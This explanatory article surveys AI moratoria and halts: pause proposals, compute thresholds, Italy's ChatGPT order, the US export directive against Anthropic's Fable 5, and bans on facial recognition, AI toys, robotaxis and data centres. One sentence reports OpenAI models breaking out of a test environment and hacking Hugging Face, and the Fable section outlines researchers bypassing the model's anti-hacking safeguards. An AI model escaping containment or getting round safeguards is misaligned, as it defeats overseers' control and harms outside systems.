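# Moratoria on AI: why halts across a whole sector or country are rare, and the 2023 call for a pause

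## What is the difference between stopping one AI company, one use of AI and all AI development?

A moratorium halts an activity for everyone in its scope, either for a set time or until stated conditions are met. Many who call for a moratorium on artificial intelligence think developers are building systems faster than anyone can learn to control them. Others have more immediate worries, such as the electricity and water that data centres consume. In the best-known call, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training the most powerful systems for at least six months. Governments have so far stopped particular products and uses of AI, but halts to AI development in general have mostly remained proposals.

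Politicians and journalists use "pause", "ban", "freeze" and "moratorium" more or less interchangeably, for measures as different as taking one chatbot offline in one country and stopping a line of research worldwide.

### What there is to stop

Developers make an AI model by repeatedly running data through a large set of numbers and adjusting those numbers until the outputs are close to what they want. The whole computation is called a training run. Its size is measured by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations the computers carry out (often written FLOP, for floating-point operations). A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is the most capable of its time or close to it, so a model loses the label as better ones appear. OpenAI's GPT-4, which the signatories of the 2023 letter used as their threshold, was a frontier model when they wrote but has long since fallen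 behind.

A training run of 10²⁵ operations (ten trillion trillion) would take about 317 years on a single chip that performed a thousand trillion operations a second without stopping. Ten thousand such chips would need under twelve days. Frontier training therefore takes many thousands of advanced chips. Few organisations can assemble that many, so a halt to frontier training would directly bind only a few. Much of the thinking in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) about how governments could stop frontier training relies on this need for chips. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that regards advanced AI as a likely cause of human extinction.

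A compute threshold turns this into a rule by applying the halt only to systems above a given amount of training compute. In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the staff defended the idea by saying that most researchers regard total training computation as a good proxy for how powerful a system is. There is less agreement on where to set the threshold. Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026, and the House version sets the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The head of a new government department would adjust the figure every year. S. 2938, an earlier Senate bill on testing advanced AI, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, according to the summary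 on Congress Docket, a website that tracks legislation. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore be above the threshold in the House version of the Sanders-Casar bill but below the one in S. 2938.

Stopping training and stopping use have different effects because a trained model is in effect a file, which its owner can copy and run on other machines. If a government stops training, people keep the products they already have but lose, or wait for, the next generation. If it stops use, customers lose a product that same day, but the developer still has the model and may go on training its successor. Casar was defending a halt to training when he said, as quoted in Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026), "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT." The AI Kill Switch Act, which Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, concerns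 systems already running. It would require developers to be able to suspend or shut down their advanced systems, which could include cutting off users, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

Some activities fall between training and public use, and a carelessly defined halt will miss them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, an AI development platform. A halt to public release would not have prevented that, and a halt to new training runs might not have either. Under Sanders and Casar's broader pause, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune a covered system (fine-tuning is a shorter round of further training on an existing model), or deploy one they had not yet released. A rule that broad probably needs an exception for repairs, since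 developers also use fine-tuning to remove faults from models already on the market.

### Four kinds of halt

An order against one company stops a named firm or product, usually over a specific breach or danger, while competitors carry on as before. Governments have issued such orders against OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill of July 2026, would let the US commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", WLRN reports. Such a suspension could halt much of a firm's research, but it would still be an order against one company because the secretary would have to find the danger in that firm's conduct.

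A sector moratorium halts one use of AI, or one part of the AI industry, for everyone involved. Some governments have imposed one on facial recognition. In July 2026 New York became the first US state to impose one on large new data centres, which house the computers that developers use to train and run their models.

A jurisdiction-wide moratorium halts AI development or deployment in general across a state, a country or a bloc. The pause proposed in the Sanders–Casar bill is a clear example, though both the House and Senate versions were still in committee in November 2026. The pause would exempt smaller models, but it still belongs in this class because it would cover systems based on how much computation went into them, whatever their purpose.

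A halt that covers a whole country can still be limited to one sector. In March 2026 Sanders introduced a different bill, which the U.S. Senate (2026) sent to its commerce committee, for a moratorium on new data centres until Congress passes a law that protects the public from the dangers of AI. The halt would apply across the United States, but it is a sector moratorium because it would stop only construction, and developers could go on training models in existing data centres.

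In a global pause, all countries able to carry out a class of AI development agree to halt it and keep to that agreement. Barnett and Scher propose one called "Halt", a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying frontier systems until researchers have justified confidence that progress can resume without catastrophic risk. They think this could take decades. They concede that the political will is missing now, and ask governments to start by building the technical, legal and institutional means to stop, which they call an "Off Switch".

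Extending a halt from one country to the whole world changes the incentives as well as the area, because each party's consent depends on everyone else's. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too. A month later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, attached a similar condition to slowing down. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, uses both statements to support a national measure, although they actually support an international one.

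### Six questions to ask of any halt

Halts on AI can differ in whom they bind, which activity they stop (training, release, use or the building of data centres), and what triggers them. They can also differ in who has the power to order them, how long they last and what ends them.

Governor Kathy Hochul imposed New York's data centre moratorium on her own authority, without waiting for the legislature, by signing Executive Order 62 on July 14, 2026. It applies to anyone who wants to build or expand a data centre that uses 50 megawatts of power or more. The state's environmental department stops construction by withholding discretionary permits, unless it had already deemed the application complete, as officials explained in Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026). The order responded to concern about utility bills, natural resources and the effect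 on local communities.

Reuters called New York's halt on data centres a one-year moratorium, and Hochul's office spoke of up to a year. But Mondaq's legal commentary *New York Enacts First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) points out that the order contains no such limit. The halt ends when the state finalises its environmental standards for data centres, even if that takes longer than a year.

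This is a formal moratorium because Hochul announced a decision to stop. If her officials had instead withheld approvals without any formal decision, the halt would have been a de facto moratorium, and builders would have noticed little difference.

The Sanders–Casar pause has no end date either. It would last until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written the required safety rules, so an administration that was slow to fill posts would prolong it, intentionally or not.

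The table gives the typical answers for each kind of halt. Individual cases can depart from them.

| | Order against one company | Sector moratorium | Jurisdiction-wide moratorium | Global pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | One named firm | Everyone engaged in one use or one part of the industry | All developers or deployers in a state, country or bloc | Developers in every country able to do the work |
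| What stops | Usually the release or use of a product | One use, or the building of data centres | Training, release or both | Frontier training, often release as well |
| Trigger | A specific breach or danger | Harm linked to that activity | A general judgement about AI risk | The same judgement, shared by rival governments |
| Who has the power | A regulator or minister | A council, legislature or governor | Usually a legislature, through a new law | Governments, by agreement |
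| How long | Until the authority is satisfied | A fixed term, or until rules are ready | Until new institutions exist | Open, possibly decades |
| What ends it | A repair, a settlement or a withdrawn order | Rules for that activity | A working regulator with safety rules | Agreed confidence that work can resume safely |

The reason for a halt tends to affect how it can end. A regulator that has stopped one firm over one fault can usually say what repair would be enough. In a general or global halt, the danger is largely a forecast about systems that nobody has built yet, so it is much harder to say what would resolve it. Barnett and Scher write that the field does not yet know all the technical problems it would have to solve before their Halt could end.

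### Bans, licences and pacing

A ban is a prohibition with no built-in end. The Sanders–Casar bill contains both a ban and a pause. It would "permanently ban" superintelligent AI and "temporarily pause" advanced AI development, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. The reach of the ban depends on what counts as superintelligent. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The Standard describes the definition in the proposed ban as AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields. A system that only matched human abilities would be banned under the first wording, but under the second it would be banned only if it could also destroy or disempower humanity.

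The name given to a halt is not a reliable guide to its type. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a "prohibition" on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Because this prohibition has conditions for lifting it, it is a moratorium, though perhaps a very long one.

Under a licensing rule the activity continues, but each firm needs permission first. Sanders and Casar would adopt such a rule after their pause, requiring federal approval before any advanced system could go into use, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 instead created a voluntary scheme, in which developers can give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before other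 trusted partners receive them. Some officials had earlier likened the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the US agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The relevant section of the final text in the Federal Register does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. This limits what officials can do under the order, but Congress can still pass a licensing law. A licensing rule can also become a de facto moratorium if the regulator grants no licences.

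Pacing means limiting the speed of AI progress without stopping it. OpenAI suggested one version in a statement that the 2023 signatories quoted. Under it, the most advanced developers would at some point agree to limit the growth of the compute they use for new models. A firm that had planned to use ten times as much compute for its next model might then use three times as much. Amodei urged a slower pace in an essay of September 12, 2026, and the heads of several rival companies agreed with him. They were endorsing pacing, which does not commit any of them to a moratorium.

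The "AI moratorium" that the US Congress debated in 2025 would have barred state and local governments from enforcing their laws regulating AI for ten years, so it would have halted regulation rather than AI development. The House passed it 215–214 as part of a tax and immigration bill (Washington Examiner, *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*). The Senate voted 99–1 to remove it on July 1, 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill*, 2025). That November, House leaders considered reviving it through the annual defence bill (Lima-Strong, *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight*, 2025).

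## How do governments stop a single AI company or product?

Governments usually stop an AI product by using a law that predates it. In 2023, Italy used data protection law to restrict ChatGPT's use of personal data, and in 2026 the United States used export controls to restrict foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. Neither law lets officials shut down a chatbot directly, but in each case the company took the product offline itself.

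### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On March 20, 2023 a fault in ChatGPT exposed users' conversations and subscribers' payment details. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, told OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy until the service complied with privacy law. The halt took effect immediately, according to *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023), from the Italian news agency AGI. The leak had drawn the Garante's attention, but the regulator also complained that OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data, had no legal basis for training its models on that data, and did not check users' ages.

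The Garante's power came from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Article 58 allows a national authority to limit or ban a company's processing of personal data, temporarily or permanently. The Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, signed the order alone under an urgency procedure, and the other members ratified it nine days later. OpenAI had 20 days to reply. A chatbot with user accounts can hardly serve Italians without handling their data. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that OpenAI blocked access from Italy.

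After a video call and two letters from OpenAI, the Garante set out its terms on April 11 in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). It listed nine measures, seven of them due by April 30. OpenAI had to explain publicly how it used people's data for training, including the data of people who had never used ChatGPT. It had to give users and non-users tools to object to that use and to have false statements about them corrected or deleted. It could no longer rely on its contract with users as the legal ground for training on their data, and it had to ask new and returning users in Italy for their age. The other two measures, a plan to verify users' ages and an information campaign in the Italian media, were due in May. None of the measures required OpenAI to withdraw or retrain a model.

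The Garante promised to suspend the halt once OpenAI had carried out the first seven measures, and ChatGPT returned to Italy on April 28. By then OpenAI had made its privacy policy easier to find and added a form that let Europeans refuse to have their data used for training, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*.

The investigation went on for another year and a half. The Garante's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign. The charges included failing to report the March 2023 leak to the Garante and training models without first identifying a legal basis.

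OpenAI appealed, and in Tribunale di Roma (2026) the judge annulled the decision because the Garante no longer had authority over the case. Under the GDPR, a company with a base in the EU answers mainly to the regulator of the country where that base is. The Irish regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU base in February 2024, while the Italian case was still open. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended by then, but the judge held that a change of base moves the whole case if no authority has yet taken a final decision. She did not examine OpenAI's nine other grounds of appeal, so the judgment leaves open whether ChatGPT broke the law in 2023. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), written the day after the ruling, said it overturned the substance of the Garante's decision, but the judge's written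 reasons do not support that description.

The appeal concerned the fine and the campaign, not the original halt. The judge noted that any national authority may still take provisional measures when people's rights need urgent protection, even if another country's regulator leads the case. Italy could probably therefore halt ChatGPT again at short notice, but Ireland's regulator would normally have to impose any fine for the same conduct.

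### The US directive against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable was public and had safeguards against its use for hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work. Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable into identifying software vulnerabilities despite the safeguards. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

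On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it now needed a licence to export either model, or to give any foreign national access to it, even inside the United States. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it did not comply, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn.

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. He sent an "is informed" letter, in which the department privately tells one company that it needs a licence for something it could previously export without one. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to firms selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. When the law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, it knew of no earlier case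 in which the method had been applied to a particular frontier model.

Lutnick wrote in his letter that the danger was use by military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to bypass a model's safeguards. The two explanations are compatible, because a foreign service that could fully bypass Fable's safeguards would have something close to Mythos.

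Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received the letter at 5:21 that afternoon. The restriction also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Because the company couldn't reliably check customers' nationality in real time, it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed online.

Anthropic's technical staff then met officials almost every day and trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic says the classifier stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. On June 26 the department let Anthropic restore Mythos to listed organisations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list covered over 100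 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement altogether on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable was available again the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the department can reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic breaks these commitments or if circumstances change.

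### Chatbots, driverless cars and shop cameras

The Garante had already used its GDPR power on February 2, 2023 against Luka, the US company behind Replika, a chatbot that acts as a friend or romantic partner. It objected that Replika had no age checks and gave replies unsuitable for children. The Garante suspended the order in June 2023 on the condition that Luka make changes, and fined the company €5 million in 2025.

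In January 2025 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, restricted the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek, a chatbot that had gained millions of downloads within days (Garante, 2026). The companies had told the Garante that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them, so there was much less to negotiate about than there had been with OpenAI.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles could stop Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, by suspending permits the company needed to operate. On October 2, 2023, another car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which struck her and dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. On October 24, the department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for carrying the public. It said that the vehicles were not safe for public operation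 and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver on board, and its competitor Waymo kept running driverless taxis. The suspension had no end date. The department told Cruise how to apply to get its permits back, and would approve the application only once it was satisfied.

In December 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. Rite Aid had used the technology in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC's complaint, it wrongly flagged customers, and staff then followed, searched or accused them. The FTC treated this as an unfair practice under its founding statute of 1914 and as a breach of a data security order that Rite Aid had accepted in 2010. The ban applied only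 to Rite Aid and was part of a settlement that also required the company to delete the images and any algorithms built from them.

A government can also block a service without the company's help by having internet providers cut it off. Indonesia did this in January 2026 to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, after users used it to create sexualised images of real women and children. Malaysia followed a day later. Both countries restored access within about a month, after promises of new safeguards.

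### What makes these orders possible

These authorities could act quickly because they already had the legal power. The Garante stopped ChatGPT ten days after the leak, California stopped Cruise 22 days after the accident, and the Commerce Department acted three days after Anthropic released its models. By contrast, Senator Sanders and Representative Casar need Congress to pass their bill before the pause they propose can begin.

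A product is also easier to stop when officials can reach the company that controls it. OpenAI and Anthropic run their models on computers they own or rent, and customers use the models over the internet, so each company could end access within hours. An order to stop would achieve much less if the developer had published the model for anyone to download, because the downloaded copies would keep working.

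Each company also had a specific problem to fix. Anthropic could target the technique in Amazon's report with its new classifier, and OpenAI could work through the Garante's list.

An authority can order a halt before deciding what will end it, but it has to decide at some point. The Garante set out its terms 12 days after its first order. The Commerce Department seems to have settled its terms in private talks. Six days into the department's halt, four House members, two from each party, were still asking Lutnick by letter what criteria he would use to lift it and who would decide (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026).

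### Short notice, disputed evidence and political discretion

Anthropic and the US government disagree about how much warning the company had. An official said that the administration spent hours early on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at the company said that the first call came at 1 p.m., and that the caller demanded it take both models down within 90 minutes because of an unexplained national security threat. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*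 reports that a senior official also complained that the company had not taken the request seriously enough. Even by the government's account, Anthropic had less than a day to answer a technical allegation about a very widely used product.

Italy's order met a similar objection. Days later, the lawyer Carlo Blengino wrote in a mailing-list message (quoted in Benedetto, 2023) that the Garante had not explained why the matter was too urgent to wait for its full board to meet. The leak was ten days old by then, and the training the Garante objected to had been going on for much longer. The Garante answered part of the criticism by ratifying the order and negotiating with OpenAI within two weeks.

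The evidence against Fable is harder to assess. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and says that every one could produce the same demonstration of an exploit as Fable. If so, disabling Fable denied an attacker very little. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company's position, Dawn reports. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result of its tests. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. He said the department's AI testing centre makes such assessments, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic says that researchers from that centre later judged both its old and new safeguards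 extraordinarily strong. That supports the company's case, but it does not settle how dangerous the bypass was.

The department may also have lacked the power to impose the restriction at all. Export rules cover the "release" of technology to a foreigner. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, someone who types a question into Fable never sees the model's code or its weights (the numbers that the developer sets in training), and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government's best reply is probably that access gradually gives away some of the technology, because a rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. The essay considers this argument weak, because the rules do not treat handing over finished software as a release, even though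 a determined engineer can reconstruct source code from it. It also notes that the rule Lutnick cited covers military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, yet he restricted foreigners from all countries.

No court ruled on the question. Legion LegalTech, a US company that had lost access to the models, sued on June 23 (The Next Web, 2026), but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). A short halt can easily end before a court reviews it, and the department keeps a power that no court has tested.

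Critics of the directive worry most about officials' discretion. Earlier in 2026 the administration had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. This does not prove the June directive was retaliation, but outsiders have trouble telling a safety decision from a political one when officials can act by private letter, on evidence they need not publish. At the July hearing Rep. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said the administration increasingly makes policy through letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply equally to all. Kessler replied that such letters, unlike licence decisions, do not need sign-off from other departments. He expected more rules on frontier models, but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

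The directive probably affected companies other than Anthropic. In the same month, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, without any public order. Kessler told the committee that companies now know the department has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary scheme in the president's June executive order.

### The European Commission's power over a single provider

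Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants them to do it through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The EU's AI Act comes closer to this than export control does. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Under Article 93, it can ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict a model's availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

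The Commission can first demand documents and test the model itself, and its AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" in which the provider offers commitments. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them binding and close the matter. The provider normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission imposes a measure, whereas Anthropic had a few hours in June. The Commission can shorten the ten-day minimum in an emergency.

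Article 93 covers only the European market, so a provider could still sell a withdrawn model elsewhere. No restriction, withdrawal or recall under the article was publicly known by October 2026. The Commission had held the power for only about two months by then, and providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the act.

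## When has a whole use of AI, or the building of data centres, been halted?

Since 2019, cities, states and national governments have halted several uses of AI for everyone in their territory. Halts on police use of facial recognition go back furthest, and more recent ones cover AI therapy, toys containing chatbots and driverless taxis. Governments have also halted the building of data centres, mostly because of the electricity and water they use.

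### Facial recognition

Facial recognition software compares a face in a photograph or video with a database of known faces. In May 2019 San Francisco became the first US city to ban its police and other departments from using the software, according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Francisco bans city use of facial recognition technology tools* (2019). The city had been reviewing its surveillance tools since a licence plate reader misidentified Denise Green's car as stolen and six officers forced her to her knees at gunpoint.

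San Francisco's city departments may not "obtain, retain, access, or use" facial recognition technology or any information that comes from it. *San Francisco Bans Facial Recognition Technology Amidst Wave of Government Scrutiny* (2019), a commentary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, points out that private businesses still may. The ordinance is a ban that lasts until the city changes it.

The Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, passed it by eight votes to one. The digital rights group EFF welcomed the vote because the software misidentifies women and people of colour more often than others. EFF added that better accuracy would not be enough, since police could soon use the technology to track people in real time. That argument supports a ban, whereas someone who objected only to the errors could accept a moratorium that ended once the software passed a test.

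San Francisco's supervisors had to amend the ordinance within months because its wording also covered city employees' iPhones, which use face recognition to unlock. It was harder to prevent police from evading the ban. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked police in neighbouring places, where the technology was legal, to run suspects' photographs through it for them.

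The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1215* (2019), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed that October, placed a moratorium on police using facial recognition on body cameras or running the footage through such software later. Police could still use it with other cameras, according to Security Today's *California Becomes Third State to Ban Facial Recognition Software* (2019). When Newsom signed the bill, the ACLU of Southern California noted that it had a three-year limit. The law took effect in January 2020 and lapsed on January 1, 2023.

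California legislators then tried to bring the rule back with *AB1034*, but the bill failed. *AB1034* credits the old law with "preventing misidentification". That claim is hard to test, partly because Axon, the best-known maker of body cameras, had decided in 2019 not to add facial recognition. The moratorium may mostly have stopped something few police forces were doing yet.

Virginia and New Orleans both banned police use of facial recognition and soon relaxed their bans. From July 2021, local police in Virginia could not use the technology without specific authorisation from the legislature. A year later, the legislature allowed it under conditions. The software had to reach 98% accuracy in tests by a federal standards agency, with little variation between demographic groups. Police could not use it to track people live or rely on a match to get a warrant.

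The New Orleans city council banned police use of facial recognition in December 2020, then allowed it again in July 2022 for investigating violent crime, after a rise in murders. In 2025 The Washington Post reported that officers had been receiving live alerts from a private network of face-scanning cameras, apparently outside the 2022 rules.

The European Commission considered a moratorium at about the same time as these cities and states. In a draft of its White Paper on AI that leaked in January 2020, officials raised the idea of banning facial recognition in public spaces for three to five years while they worked out how to assess and manage the risks. But they worried that such a broad ban could hold back the technology, and the Commission dropped the idea from the version it published in February.

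Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned police from identifying people in public places by live face scanning or similar methods, with some exceptions. Police may still use these methods to find missing people or victims of abduction or trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate suspects in certain serious crimes. A member state must first pass a law permitting this, and a judge or independent authority must normally approve each use. The act has separate, looser rules for searches of recorded footage. The ban has no end date, but the European Commission must review the list of prohibited practices every year.

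In September 2021 Michelle Bachelet, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for a moratorium on selling and using AI systems that seriously threaten human rights until adequate safeguards exist, and for a ban on any that cannot comply with human rights law. She had no power to impose either, and no government adopted the moratorium as she described it. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly passed a non-binding resolution asking states to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law.

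### AI therapy, talking toys and robotaxis

Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, when Governor JB Pritzker signed a law against it. Nobody may offer therapy in the state through AI alone. Licensed therapists may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, but not to make treatment decisions or conduct therapy with a client. The state can fine offenders up to $10,000 per violation. The ban has no end date, so only the legislature or a court could end it. It probably has little effect on people who confide in a general-purpose chatbot, as long as the company does not present the product as therapy.

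California and New York both chose moratoria on AI in toys. State Senator Steve Padilla proposed California's bill in January 2026. The final votes were 40–0 in the Senate and 74–1 in the Assembly, according to LegiScan's *CA SB867* (2026), and the governor approved it on September 10. It forbids anyone to make or sell a toy that contains a companion chatbot, meaning one that can keep up a human-like relationship over many conversations. The final text, on GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), defines a toy as a product for children under 16 and repeals the ban on January 1, 2031.

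*First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, describes a four-year moratorium on AI toys and cites researchers who found that such toys would discuss sexually explicit topics in depth. Padilla wanted the four years to give lawmakers time to write safety rules, but the prohibition ends on the same date whether or not they do.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's version on November 24, 2026. It covers toys for children aged 12 and under, takes effect on February 22, 2027 and expires five years later, according to ConsumerAffairs' *New York bans AI chatbot toys for five years*. Sellers risk penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation. A talking robot designed for 14-year-olds could therefore be sold in New York but not in California.

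On the day Hochul signed, the children's media group Common Sense Media published tests of five such toys and reported that they could give children inappropriate replies. The sample was small, and the results came too late to influence the legislature's vote. The Toy Association, which represents manufacturers, opposes moratoria and would rather study whether the products are safe.

China's halt on robotaxi permits was less formal. On March 31, 2026, more than 100 driverless taxis run by the technology company Baidu stopped on the streets of Wuhan, stranding passengers. Bloomberg's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* reported, citing unnamed sources, that regulators then suspended new permits across the country. Companies could not add cars to their fleets, begin new tests or expand to another city. Baidu's service in Wuhan stopped altogether, but its competitors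 Pony AI and WeRide kept running the taxis they already had.

No ministry confirmed the suspension, and Reuters said it could not immediately verify it (*China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*). If Bloomberg's sources are right, the suspension was in effect a moratorium. Officials had also withheld permits for several months from late 2024, after residents of Wuhan protested that robotaxis would put taxi drivers out of work.

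Regulators completed an industry-wide safety review in late June and gradually began to issue permits again. One of the first went to the company Momenta for trials in Shenzhen, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). Neither Baidu nor the government had explained the outage by then, so outsiders could not tell whether the review had fixed the fault or only satisfied officials that permits could resume. In August the industry ministry issued China's first mandatory safety standard for highly automated cars, but it does not take effect until July 2027, according to Cheng's *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

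### Halts on building data centres

A data centre moratorium leaves every use of AI legal but restricts the building of facilities that AI developers need. The earliest ones predate the current demand for AI. In 2019 Singapore stopped releasing state land for data centres and stopped allowing new ones on other land, because they were using a growing share of its limited land and electricity. By 2020 they used about 7% of the country's electricity. The government reopened applications in 2022, but only for a small amount of new capacity and under strict efficiency requirements. By then, data centre developers had begun building across the border in the Malaysian state of Johor.

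In 2019, Amsterdam and the neighbouring municipality of Haarlemmermeer also stopped new data centres for about a year because of pressure on land and the power grid. In February 2022 the Dutch national government stopped municipalities from permitting very large data centres for nine months, while Meta was planning one in the farming town of Zeewolde. The halt applied to sites of more than 10 hectares that drew at least 70 megawatts, and exempted two areas in the north of the country. The government later restricted such sites to those areas permanently.

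Hochul's order of July 2026 applies to data centres of 50 megawatts or more. It exempts sites used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or certain research, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). Projects that need only local permits can go ahead, and the more than 130 data centres already in the state can keep running.

State legislators had passed a stricter moratorium in June. It would apply to data centres of 20 megawatts or more and require them to produce their own energy, some of it renewable, according to WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026). Its sponsor, State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, said she still supported Hochul's order because the state needed to act quickly, according to Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026). Tech:NYC, a trade group whose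 members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, prefers the order to the bill.

Hochul has until the end of 2026 to sign or veto the bill. She had done neither by November 23, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026). In WAMC's *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself* (2026), the reporter Jon Campbell says technology companies can live with her moratorium but "really, really hate" the legislature's.

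Before New York acted, Maine's legislature passed a bill to halt data centres larger than 20 megawatts until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on April 24, 2026. In her office's *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*, Mills says she supports a moratorium and would have signed the bill if it had exempted a project at a former mill in the town of Jay. The House then voted 72–65 to override the veto, far short of the two-thirds needed, according to Budion's *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills' veto* (2026).

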